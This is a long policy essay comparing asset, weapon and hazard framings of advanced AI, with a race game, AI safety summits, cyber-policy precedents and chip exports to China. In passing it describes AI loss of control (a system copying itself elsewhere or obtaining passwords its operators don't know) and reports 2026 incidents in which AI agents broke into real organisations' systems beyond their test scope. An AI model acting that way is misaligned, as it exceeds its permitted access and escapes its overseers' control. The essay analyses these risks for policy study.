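Bessent wanted people to control military AI and the United States to stay ahead in it. An official who sees advanced AI as a hazard would share the first aim but doubt that the second makes anyone safe, because a country that won the competition could still suffer a disaster caused by its own AI.

Officials who frame advanced AI as a catastrophic hazard think it is more like a virus that escapes from a laboratory than like a missile. A missile mostly endangers the other side, so its owner is safer if nobody else has one. An escaped virus infects the laboratory's own city first, and being ahead in virus research doesn't protect that city. These officials needn't think an AI disaster is likely, only that it would be bad enough to matter and that being ahead of other states wouldn't prevent it.

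### Four sources of danger

The first source of catastrophic risk is accidents. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance its grid, and the system misreads an unusual storm and cuts off power in three countries. Nobody attacked the grid, and engineers can switch the system off once they understand what happened. The country that uses AI most widely has the most to lose from such failures, and it may well be the country that builds the best models.

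Loss of control is harder to end. The AI system acts outside human direction and people can't easily stop it, perhaps because it has copied itself to other computers or obtained passwords its operators don't know about. The builder is probably in danger first here too, since the system starts on the builder's machines.

A small group could also misuse a model, for example to make a pathogen or to attack hospitals. The last source of risk is unintended escalation, which could happen if two armed forces rely on AI that reacts within seconds. One system could mistake an exercise for an attack and respond, the other could retaliate, and people could die before either president heard about it.

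The weapon frame covers misuse almost completely, and officials who see AI as either a weapon or a hazard would want to check who can use a dangerous model. It covers escalation only partly, because rules on human control of weapons could slow an exchange between two states, but limits on possession wouldn't help much when both already have the systems. A warning channel between governments, like the one Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, seems more useful against escalation than a licence.

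Accidents and loss of control mostly fall outside the weapon frame, because they involve no hostile user who must be denied access to the model. A laboratory with perfect security and honest staff could still lose control of a model it built.

Officials could adopt the hazard frame because they think AI is unreliable or because they think it is becoming too capable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* distinguishes three views of AI. People who think current AI is overhyped worry about premature deployment, among other things. Those who consider AI powerful but manageable worry about brittle systems, users who trust them too much, and dangerous capabilities reaching more people. Only the third group, which thinks AI may become far more powerful than humans, counts loss of control among its main risks.

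### The race as a game

Officials who see advanced AI as an asset and officials who see it as a hazard can agree on what they want and still choose opposite policies, as an invented example shows. Two states compete over advanced AI. Being ahead is worth 10 to a state, being level with its rival is worth 5, and being behind is worth 0. Each state loses 100 in a disaster, whichever of them caused it. Each state either races or holds back, and the probability of disaster is 0 if neither races, *p* if one does and 2*p* if both do.

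If the rival holds back, a state can expect 10 − 100*p* from racing and 5 from holding back. If the rival races, it can expect 5 − 200*p* from racing and 0 − 100*p* from holding back. Whatever the rival does, racing improves the state's position by 5 and adds an expected loss of 100*p*, so racing is better than holding back when *p* is below 5 percent and worse when *p* is above it.

| What the two states do | Result if *p* is 3 percent | Result if *p* is 6 percent |
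|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 7 for the racer, −3 for the other | 4 for the racer, −6 for the other |
| Both race | −1 each | −7 each |

At 3 percent, if the rival holds back, racing gives 10 − 3 = 7, which is better than the 5 from holding back. If the rival races, racing gives 5 − 6 = −1, which is better than the −3 from holding back. Both states therefore race and end up with −1, although they would each get 5 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

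At 6 percent, a state that races against a restrained rival gets 10 − 6 = 4, which is less than the 5 it would get by also holding back. Against a rival that races, it gets 5 − 12 = −7 by racing and −6 by holding back. So it should hold back whether or not its rival does.

An official who holds the asset frame treats *p* as close to zero, so only the 10, the 5 and the 0 matter. An official who holds the hazard frame puts *p* higher, or thinks a disaster would mean a loss far greater than 100. (If the loss were 1,000, the dividing line would fall to half a percent.) Both officials are being rational, and they may care equally about humanity.

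In this game, a treaty matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is above 5 percent, each state would hold back without a treaty, provided it believed the estimate. Below that level, both states would gain from an agreement, but neither would keep it without outside pressure.

### What the game leaves out

The example assumes that each state can see what the other is doing. At 3 percent, a state that secretly breaks an agreement gets 7 instead of 5, and its honest partner gets −3 instead of 5. Neither should sign unless it can verify the other's compliance, and governments don't yet have reliable ways to do that.

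The example also gives both states the same *p*. If one has careful laboratories that add 2 percent and the other has careless ones that add 8, the careful state should race and the careless one should stop. In practice, the careless state may be careless partly because it thinks the danger is small. The careful state might also argue that its own racing makes everyone safer, because by winning it could prevent its rival from continuing. The game can't represent this argument, because in it racing can only add risk.

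Some officials would also object to valuing being behind at 0. If they expect the loser to be subjugated, it might be worth −50. At 6 percent, a state should still hold back if its rival does, because holding back gives 5 and racing gives 4. But if the rival races, holding back now gives −56 and racing gives −7. Each state's best policy is therefore to copy its rival, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back.

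The two states decide only once whether to race. If both raced every year, each adding 3 percentage points of risk, the yearly chance of disaster would be 6 percent. Each year's decision could still look sensible by itself, but the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be about 46 percent.

The hardest problem is that nobody knows *p*. An official who puts it at 3 percent and one who puts it at 6 percent should choose opposite policies, and there is no existing method for determining which of them is right. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a research topic.

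### From Bletchley to the incidents of 2026

The hazard frame entered a widely supported government text in November 2023, when Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, took part. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It named misuse and "unintended issues of control" as possible causes, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also called many AI risks "inherently international", which is close to the central claim of the hazard frame.

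The governments gave up very little by signing the declaration, and one that wanted to race to develop AI could sign without changing its plans. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding, support a research network and develop their own policies, which could differ according to "national circumstances", but they set no limits on models. The declaration opens with the benefits of AI. It doesn't mention armed forces, so it doesn't cover unintended escalation.

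At a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

The Bletchley summit's more lasting results were an institute and a report. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, which it has since renamed, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. This became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025 and second in February 2026.

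*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the second edition of the report, and its advisory panel has members nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. According to the report, more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore can't easily dismiss the findings as the work of campaigners, but nominating an adviser doesn't commit them to accepting those findings. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes that the experts made no specific policy recommendations.

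The experts found that AI had become better at working autonomously and that the risk of loss of control remained, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. They also warned that pre-release tests don't always predict how a model will behave after release, and that developers often withhold important information. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* adds that the experts thought progress up to 2030 could slow, level off or speed up. These findings help officials understand what could go wrong, but they don't provide a value for *p*.

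Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) The companies had told the agents to practise hacking, but not on those organisations.

Nobody had stolen the models, and both companies were among the world's leaders, so neither secrecy nor a lead over rivals had prevented the break-ins. The incidents are better evidence for the hazard frame than any declaration, because they show that leading laboratories can fail to keep their agents inside a test. But the damage was far from catastrophic, and the incidents don't show that people would be unable to stop a more capable system.

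### Why appeals to humanity's survival usually lose

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked why states so often fail to act against threats to everyone. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy to protect humanity from threats of its own making, such as those that could cause the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Sears thought treating such threats as national security matters could make them worse.

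Nathan Sears's doctoral dissertation, completed shortly before he died in March 2023, explains what he called macrosecuritization failure. This happens when someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns that humanity is in danger and proposes a way out, but states don't do enough to remove the danger. Sears argued that there is no world authority to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. In his account, people in each great power who want to protect humanity compete with people who want to protect the nation, and fear of a rival usually proves stronger than fear of the shared threat. *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints the dissertation's abstract.

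Sears used three variables to explain who wins this competition. The first is the stability of the balance of power, because a state that fears losing its position is less willing to show restraint. The second is the power and interests of the people at home who try to persuade the government, such as scientists or military leaders. The third is what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

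Atomic energy was one of Sears's three main cases. After the Second World War, many leading scientists and politicians wanted it put under international control. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority and offered to give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. President Truman was only half persuaded of the danger, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a 2026 summary of research that builds on Sears.

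Great powers have sometimes cooperated against catastrophic threats. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the threats on which Sears thought they had agreed. In his view, they had not agreed on international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or AI. Belfield doubts that biological weapons count as a success, since the Soviet Union joined the treaty against them and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He suggests limits on missile defences as a better example of cooperation.

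Sears died before the Bletchley summit. The summit's declaration shows that rival powers can describe AI as a shared danger, but signing it did not require them to take the extraordinary action that Sears used as his test.

Rivalry may not be the whole explanation. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how nuclear weapons became so hard to give up. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time the danger was widely accepted, governments had built their defences around the bomb. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer, but a war would be much worse if deterrence failed. People alive now get most of the benefit, while later generations bear much of the risk.

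Surveys fit this account. Many Americans and Russians have thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most didn't name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they didn't think they could do anything about it. The same could happen with AI if each new model brings a large profit and a small risk, as in the repeated version of the game.

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) are less satisfied with existing explanations. They think no attempt to make nuclear weapons or climate change a security issue for all humanity has succeeded, and they look for the reason in how such appeals treat time. Calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time may run out.

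Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that a powerful state could use these appeals to present its own interests as those of humanity. A country with the best AI might propose global limits that preserved its lead, and its rivals would have good reason to be suspicious. Hobson and Corry add that governments could justify emergency measures almost anywhere, and for as long as they liked, if they treated every distant risk to humanity as an immediate threat. Sears took some of this criticism seriously. In correspondence that Belfield quotes, he asked who defines "humanity" and admitted that his own work glossed over differences between people.

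Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks allows more lasting cooperation than identifying enemies does. Their approach seems a sensible way to avoid the dangers Hobson and Corry describe, though it might be too slow if an AI system were already out of control.

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Other critics think the hazard frame directs attention to the wrong dangers. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI already shapes policy and makes some political choices hard to reverse. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the most detailed criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of safety revisionism, by which they mean replacing established safety engineering with vague substitutes that use the same words.

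Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr as a model of good practice. Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped develop risk analysis for nuclear power, thought experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide how much is acceptable.

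Khlaaf and Myers West give the "safety case" as an example. In engineering, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers first set the acceptable level of risk, which for some safety functions is a failure rate of no more than once in 10,000 uses. AI companies have applied the term to claims that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or saying what counts as a catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to general tests of a model's capabilities, pointing out that aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design, not vehicles in general.

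Khlaaf and Myers West think this matters most in the armed forces. A commander who hears "safety case" may assume that a system has met military standards when it hasn't. Commercial models can also give an enemy new ways into military networks. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, said that such models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and didn't recommend them for operational use. Khlaaf and Myers West say fears of extinction and of a Chinese lead have made people accept these risks.

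The criticism of vague targets is convincing. The broader objection groups people who fear losing to China, which is a reason to adopt AI quickly, with people who fear an AI disaster, which is usually a reason to slow down. Some companies express both fears, and the objection is strongest against them. It is weaker against people who want an international limit on dangerous models.

Supporters of the hazard frame can also reply that established methods need a defined use, which a general-purpose model lacks. A laboratory must decide whether to train or release the model before anyone knows all the ways people will use it. Capability tests are then a reasonable place to start, even though they can't show that the model is safe in a missile battery or a hospital. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that such tests can be useful when engineers combine them with systematic safety methods.

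They described the dangers as speculative before the incidents of 2026, in which agents attacked real organisations without permission, and that description is now less convincing. But the incidents also support their preference for ordinary engineering. Laboratories could have reduced the danger by isolating their tests properly, checking the network settings and watching what the agents did. They could have taken these precautions without settling whether AI could end humanity.

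## Cyberspace as a precedent: warfighting domain, weapon and shared vulnerability

Governments argued about how to frame computer networks before they argued about how to frame AI. American officers called cyberspace a domain, meaning a place where armed forces fight, like the land or the sea. Export officials put some hacking software on a list of goods with military uses, and the engineers who repair networks treated insecure software as a weakness that everyone shares. These descriptions roughly match the asset, weapon and hazard frames, although states seek superiority in a domain rather than ownership of it. Each description led to institutions that still exist, so its consequences can be studied.

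### The fifth domain

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into an American military laptop in the Middle East, and the malicious code spread through classified and unclassified networks. William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the incident two years later in his *Foreign Affairs* article "Defending a New Domain". He wrote that the Pentagon had formally recognised cyberspace as a domain of warfare, and that this man-made domain was as critical to military operations as land, sea, air and space.

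The Pentagon's first cyberspace strategy followed in July 2011. Its first initiative was to treat cyberspace as an operational domain so that the military could "organize, train, and equip" for it. American law uses the same three verbs to describe the job of an armed service, so the label implied specific duties. US Cyber Command had started work in 2010 under a general who also ran the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. It became a full combatant command in 2018. NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain in June 2016, according to New America's *Shall I Compare Thee to a Cyber Attack?* (2018). The alliance had already decided in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of collective defence, so the 2016 decision mostly concerned planning and organisation.

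The political scientist Jordan Branch traced the term "domain" through more than a decade of American strategy and doctrine. He calls it a foundational metaphor, an unstated comparison that people make just by using a word. Officers who call the internet a domain can speak of manoeuvre and superiority without first arguing that it resembles territory, and arguments that depend on those ideas then sound natural.

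The 2004 National Military Strategy already listed cyberspace among the domains, and in December 2005 the Air Force added it to its mission statement next to air and space. The Air Force then tried to set up its own cyber command. Branch concludes that describing cyberspace as a domain was essential to expanding the military's role in cybersecurity, and that particular interests in the Pentagon used this language to argue for Cyber Command.

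The documents are good evidence of who used the term and what they wanted, but they can't show what would have happened without it. After the 2008 infection, the Pentagon would have had a reason to create some kind of cyber command under any name, so "essential" may be too strong.

A comparison with radio gives Branch's argument some support. Armies depend on radio and constantly jam each other's, yet the American military hadn't created a command for the radio spectrum. Martin Libicki of RAND pointed this out, and a former National War College teacher discussed it in the blog post *misleading cyber metaphors* (2015). The label may explain why the military treated networks differently, though networks may just have seemed newer and more alarming.

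Libicki (2012), in *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain*, thought that calling cyberspace a warfighting domain led officers to the wrong methods. He saw the practical task as creating useful effects in an opponent's systems and preventing the same in one's own. An attack over a network works only if the target has a weakness, so defenders mostly do engineering and attackers mostly do reverse engineering. The defender can also redesign the system, which is not possible with natural terrain such as mountains. Superiority is a doubtful goal too, because two countries can be inside each other's networks at the same time.

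Libicki also wanted the armed forces to protect missions before networks. If intruders disabled the computers at an air base's fuel depot, he would first ask whether crews could refuel the aircraft using paper records, while an officer who thinks of cyberspace as a domain would want to win the network back. He also doubted that the usual military staffing suited cyber operations. Enlisted personnel usually outnumber officers by more than four to one, which suits work that can be broken into routines, but cyber operations might need fewer people with more education.

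Libicki's technical points are convincing, but they didn't change the vocabulary. Cyber Command titled its 2018 vision "Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority". Three years later, The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain* still objected that calling cyberspace a domain put cyber operations "into too small a box". Supporters of the term have a bureaucratic argument that Libicki's technical points don't address, which is that a recognised domain gets a budget, a career path and a senior officer who is responsible when something goes wrong. In principle, a command could have all of these and still treat cyberspace as an engineering problem.

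However, companies own most of the networks and software that civilians rely on, and a military command can't do much about that. Cyber Command can pursue an intruder abroad, but only the manufacturer can properly repair the software a hospital uses.

### Hacking tools on an export list

In April 2013 the US Air Force designated some of its network attack tools as "weapons", according to an essay from Hurst Publishers. An Air Force general explained that the designation would help cyber programmes compete for money. That December, by contrast, diplomats put hacking tools on a list to restrict their sale.

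They did so through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries at the time that coordinated export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its controls aren't binding, and members carry them out through their own licensing systems. Hinck (2018) explains in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the Arab Spring had revealed how repressive governments used Western commercial software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France therefore proposed controls on "intrusion software", motivated more by human rights than by military security.

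To count as intrusion software, a program had to be designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside.

The negotiators controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, because researchers need to exchange samples of malicious code.

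This didn't protect researchers as much as the negotiators had hoped. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) argued that the definition confused a technique with one of its uses. Microsoft's Detours library, which companies use to repair and monitor software, intercepts and changes a program's normal execution path. BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in a similar way. The controls covered tools that find flaws and automatically write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), which researchers rely on to show which flaws are worth fixing first.

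The US Commerce Department made matters worse in May 2015 with a broad proposal to write the controls into American law. Hinck reports that companies would have needed licences to export penetration-testing products, which customers use to find security holes by attacking their own networks. A researcher might have needed a licence to send an exploit abroad, or even to show it to a foreign colleague in the same office.

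The department received almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Even Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on surveillance tools, warned that export controls could catch the wrong products, in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*. In The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*, Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American negotiators, called the original aim "noble" but said the unintended result was that defenders couldn't exchange important information.

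The department withdrew its proposal and asked the other members to narrow the language. They refused in December 2016 but agreed a year later. The new text covered software specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, rather than anything that operated or communicated with it. The members also exempted both ordinary software updates and technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

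American officials took another four years to write the new text into their own rules. Their interim rule took effect in March 2022, after a delay (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022). The final version followed in May, more than eight years after the original agreement (KPMG, *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items*, 2022).

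The American rule lets companies export the tools to most countries without an individual licence. It doesn't extend this permission to many government buyers in countries that worry the US government, with some exceptions for incident response. The permission also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's consent. Officials started by describing what the software does and ended up asking who would receive it and why. That seems a better question, but it depends on what the exporter knows and is willing to admit.

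Bratus and colleagues had proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that secretly sends people's data elsewhere without their permission. This definition covers surveillance well but leaves out a program that wipes a hospital's records or shuts down a power station. Any definition narrow enough to exempt most researchers will probably miss some attackers.

It is also unclear how much the controls helped dissidents. The EU has controlled exports of intrusion software since 2015, but Hinck notes that revelations of European sales to Middle Eastern dictators continued. A licence requirement stops a sale only if the government refuses the licence. Israel isn't a Wassenaar member but copies the group's control list, and its officials licensed the sale of the spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists.

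### Repairing what everyone uses

In November 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. The Pentagon's research agency responded by paying for a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The centre became the model for computer emergency response teams, which most countries now have. These teams collect reports of flaws and attacks, warn users and help with repairs. They exchange warnings across borders because hospitals, banks and ministries in different countries often run the same software.

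In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, attack its computer emergency response teams or use their own teams to attack others. They should also encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. The UN General Assembly asked all members to follow the norms.

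That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with taking part. Other governments could cite the norms when condemning the attack, but the norms set no penalty for it.

The response teams have a more reliable basis for cooperation than governments that refrain from attacking each other's power stations. A team that receives a warning can use it at once to protect its own country, even if the sender breaks its other promises. A government gains much less from holding back if its rival doesn't do the same.

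### What happens to one flaw

The US government repairs software flaws and also uses them to spy and to attack. When an agency finds a flaw that nobody else seems to know about, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the interests at stake) to decide whether to tell the manufacturer. The White House published the charter for this process on 15 November 2017, giving the first public explanation of how it works, according to The Washington Times (2017). A group called the Shadow Brokers had increased the demand for openness by leaking secret NSA attack tools the year before, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

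Suppose NSA analysts find a flaw in a brand of internet router that both Chinese military units and American hospitals use. Under the 2017 charter, the decision goes through six steps:

1. The NSA checks that the flaw is new and not publicly known. It then submits a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it.
2. The secretariat, which the NSA also runs, notifies the other agencies within one business day.
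3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to accept the recommendation or object. If one objects, specialists from the agencies concerned meet within seven business days and look for a compromise.
4. The Equities Review Board decides by consensus, or votes if its members can't agree.
5. An agency that disputes the result can take the case to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.
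6. If the decision is to disclose, officials try to inform the manufacturer within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reviews it every year until officials disclose it, someone else makes it public or the manufacturer fixes it.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The router's manufacturer, the hospitals and other countries whose hospitals use the same router have no seat.

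The charter's criteria reflect all three descriptions of cyberspace. For Cyber Command, the router is a way into an opponent's network, and its officers must explain how valuable that access is and whether they could get it another way. Someone who thinks of the exploit as a weapon will ask whether a hostile government already has it or could steal it. Homeland Security must consider how many hospitals use the router, how much harm an attacker could do, and whether the hospitals would install a patch. The board also weighs how much relations with companies and foreign governments could suffer if they learned that Washington had kept the flaw secret.

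Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, defended keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that they can expose "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". The argument is serious because the intelligence might itself protect hospitals.

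Whether to keep the flaw secret depends largely on how soon someone else will find it. RAND researchers who studied more than 200 secret exploits estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of such flaws in a year. At that rate, someone else has about a 25 percent chance of finding the router flaw within five years. Other researchers have put the yearly figure at 15 percent or more, which gives at least a 56 percent chance over five years. Nobody can know the true rate for a particular router, and an agency that wants to keep the flaw will prefer the lower estimate.

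The board can also choose an option between silence and disclosure, such as telling hospitals to change a setting without explaining why, warning allied governments in secret, or limiting how American agencies use the flaw. Changing the setting might partly protect American hospitals while leaving the Chinese routers vulnerable. But the sudden advice might also attract attention from people who wonder why it was issued.

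In the best-known failure, the NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after losing control of its tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, attackers used it in WannaCry, which several governments blamed on North Korea. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England.

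WannaCry's victims hadn't installed a patch that had been available for about two months, which complicates the common claim that the attack proves governments should disclose every flaw. Disclosure five years earlier would have helped much more, because many more computers would have been patched or replaced by 2017.

The process has gaps. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an attacker's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept secret. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the government within 48 hours, so American officials can't assume that Beijing faces the dilemma in the same way. But fixing a flaw in a router still protects the American hospitals that use it, whatever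 Beijing decides.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Attackers and defenders of AI systems also need the same knowledge. To find out whether a model would help a poisoner, a tester has to ask the questions a poisoner would ask. A prompt that gets around a model's refusals is an attack, but the developer also needs it to fix the problem. An export rule on "tools for bypassing AI safeguards" could easily stop a British government tester from sending results to an American laboratory.

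Private companies own most of the infrastructure in both cyberspace and AI. A defence ministry can't readily retrain a company's model, just as Cyber Command can't readily repair a company's router. Whichever agency takes charge of AI will need the developers' help, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that governments can't take that help for granted.

Thousands of people can find software flaws with a laptop, skill and patience, but only a few companies can afford the chips to train a frontier model. Officials could meet with the heads of all those companies at once, which was never possible with hackers. This advantage is temporary for any particular capability, because open-weight models have been following within months.

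Unlike a software flaw, which does nothing until somebody uses it, an AI agent can take actions that nobody requested, as the break-ins of 2026 showed. An agency that keeps a flaw secret has to worry that others will steal or rediscover it, but one that keeps a powerful model for its own use also has to worry about how the model behaves.

A dangerous ability in a model also has no equivalent of the router repair. Once every hospital has installed the repair, no one can exploit the flaw. Telling a developer that its model can plan an attack doesn't remove the ability, which may come from skills that customers are paying for. A board modelled on the American process could recommend a delay, restrict who uses the model or warn likely victims, but it could seldom remove the danger permanently.

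The history of cyberspace suggests that if a government's export rules define dangerous AI tools by the techniques they use, the rules will hinder testers and defenders early on, and officials will spend years adding exceptions for particular users and purposes. This happened with intrusion software. Something similar happened with encryption in the 1990s. Bratus and colleagues recall that the FBI investigated the developer of a privacy program for three years on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence.

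Limits on hacking tools did little, but that history doesn't support the prediction that limits on building frontier AI will fail. Hacking tools are cheap to make and easy to copy, so their makers never depended on a scarce input, as frontier AI developers depend on advanced chips. Limits on AI could still fail through smuggling or more efficient training, but evidence for that would have to come from the chip trade and the laboratories.

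## Where the frames lead to opposite policies: chips, open models and models that can hack

Since 2022 American officials have had to decide which AI chips China may buy. More recently they have had to decide whether to encourage companies to publish powerful models, and who may use models that are good at hacking. The three frames lead to different answers, but money, law and personal disputes also affected what the government did.

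### Selling AI chips to China

The asset frame supports two opposite policies on chips. Some officials want to deny them to China, because advanced chips are hard for China to make and every sale shortens the American lead. Others want to sell, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, will buy from Chinese manufacturers and fund their improvement. If Chinese companies depend on American chips, Washington can also threaten to cut off the supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months on similar grounds, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion* (2026).

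The two sides disagree mainly about whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose a Chinese company can buy 50,000 chips from a Chinese manufacturer. If it buys 50,000 better American chips instead, it gains computing power but the manufacturer loses a customer. If it buys both, its computing power more than doubles and the manufacturer loses nothing.

An official who holds the weapon frame would refuse to sell advanced chips to China, because nobody in Washington can tell whether a chip in Shanghai is running a shopping assistant or helping to plan an attack. This official cares more about who the buyer is than about the size of the American lead. But chip limits do little to restrict small weapon systems, such as the Ukrainian drones that run on much weaker hardware.

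Someone who holds the hazard frame would ask what the United States could get in return for selling chips. Extra chips help a rival to race, but a rival that gets nothing has little reason to admit inspectors. A government might sell 50,000 chips every quarter and deliver each batch only after inspectors had checked how the buyer was using the last one. The seller couldn't take back delivered chips, so its influence would depend on how badly the buyer's government wanted future deliveries.

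In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China by setting limits on processing power and on the speed of connections between chips. Gupta and Reddie describe the aim as slowing China's military modernisation, which fits both the weapon frame and the stricter version of the asset frame. Since November 2023 companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies have needed a licence wherever they operate. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had to clarify this rule in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

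President Trump changed course in December 2025, when he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, officials began to judge each licence application separately instead of presuming that they would refuse it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

The conditions served several purposes. Exporters could send China and Macau no more than half as many chips as they shipped to American customers, which protected the American lead. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters had to list remote users in China, Russia and several other countries and check limits on transfers of model weights. These requirements suit the weapon frame. Inspectors might also be able to build on them, but none requires a Chinese buyer to report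 a dangerous training run. The government also charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, which gave it a financial reason to approve sales, unrelated to any of the frames.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Gupta and Reddie see the sales as a sign that the policy had shifted from stopping weapons to industrial bargaining because officials had never defined the weapons they wanted to stop. Kessler's explanation fits that criticism. He could reply that selling older chips is another way to stay ahead, but the military concern of 2022 would still be secondary.

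By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the two chipmakers had asked to sell. Some of these sales may not have gone ahead. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon had linked both companies to the Chinese military, so an official who held only the weapon frame would hardly have approved these sales. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people say Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

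Beijing then restricted H200 imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. Chinese officials apparently agree that buying American chips creates dependence, which supports Huang's reasoning. But it also means that Washington can't create that dependence just by issuing licences.

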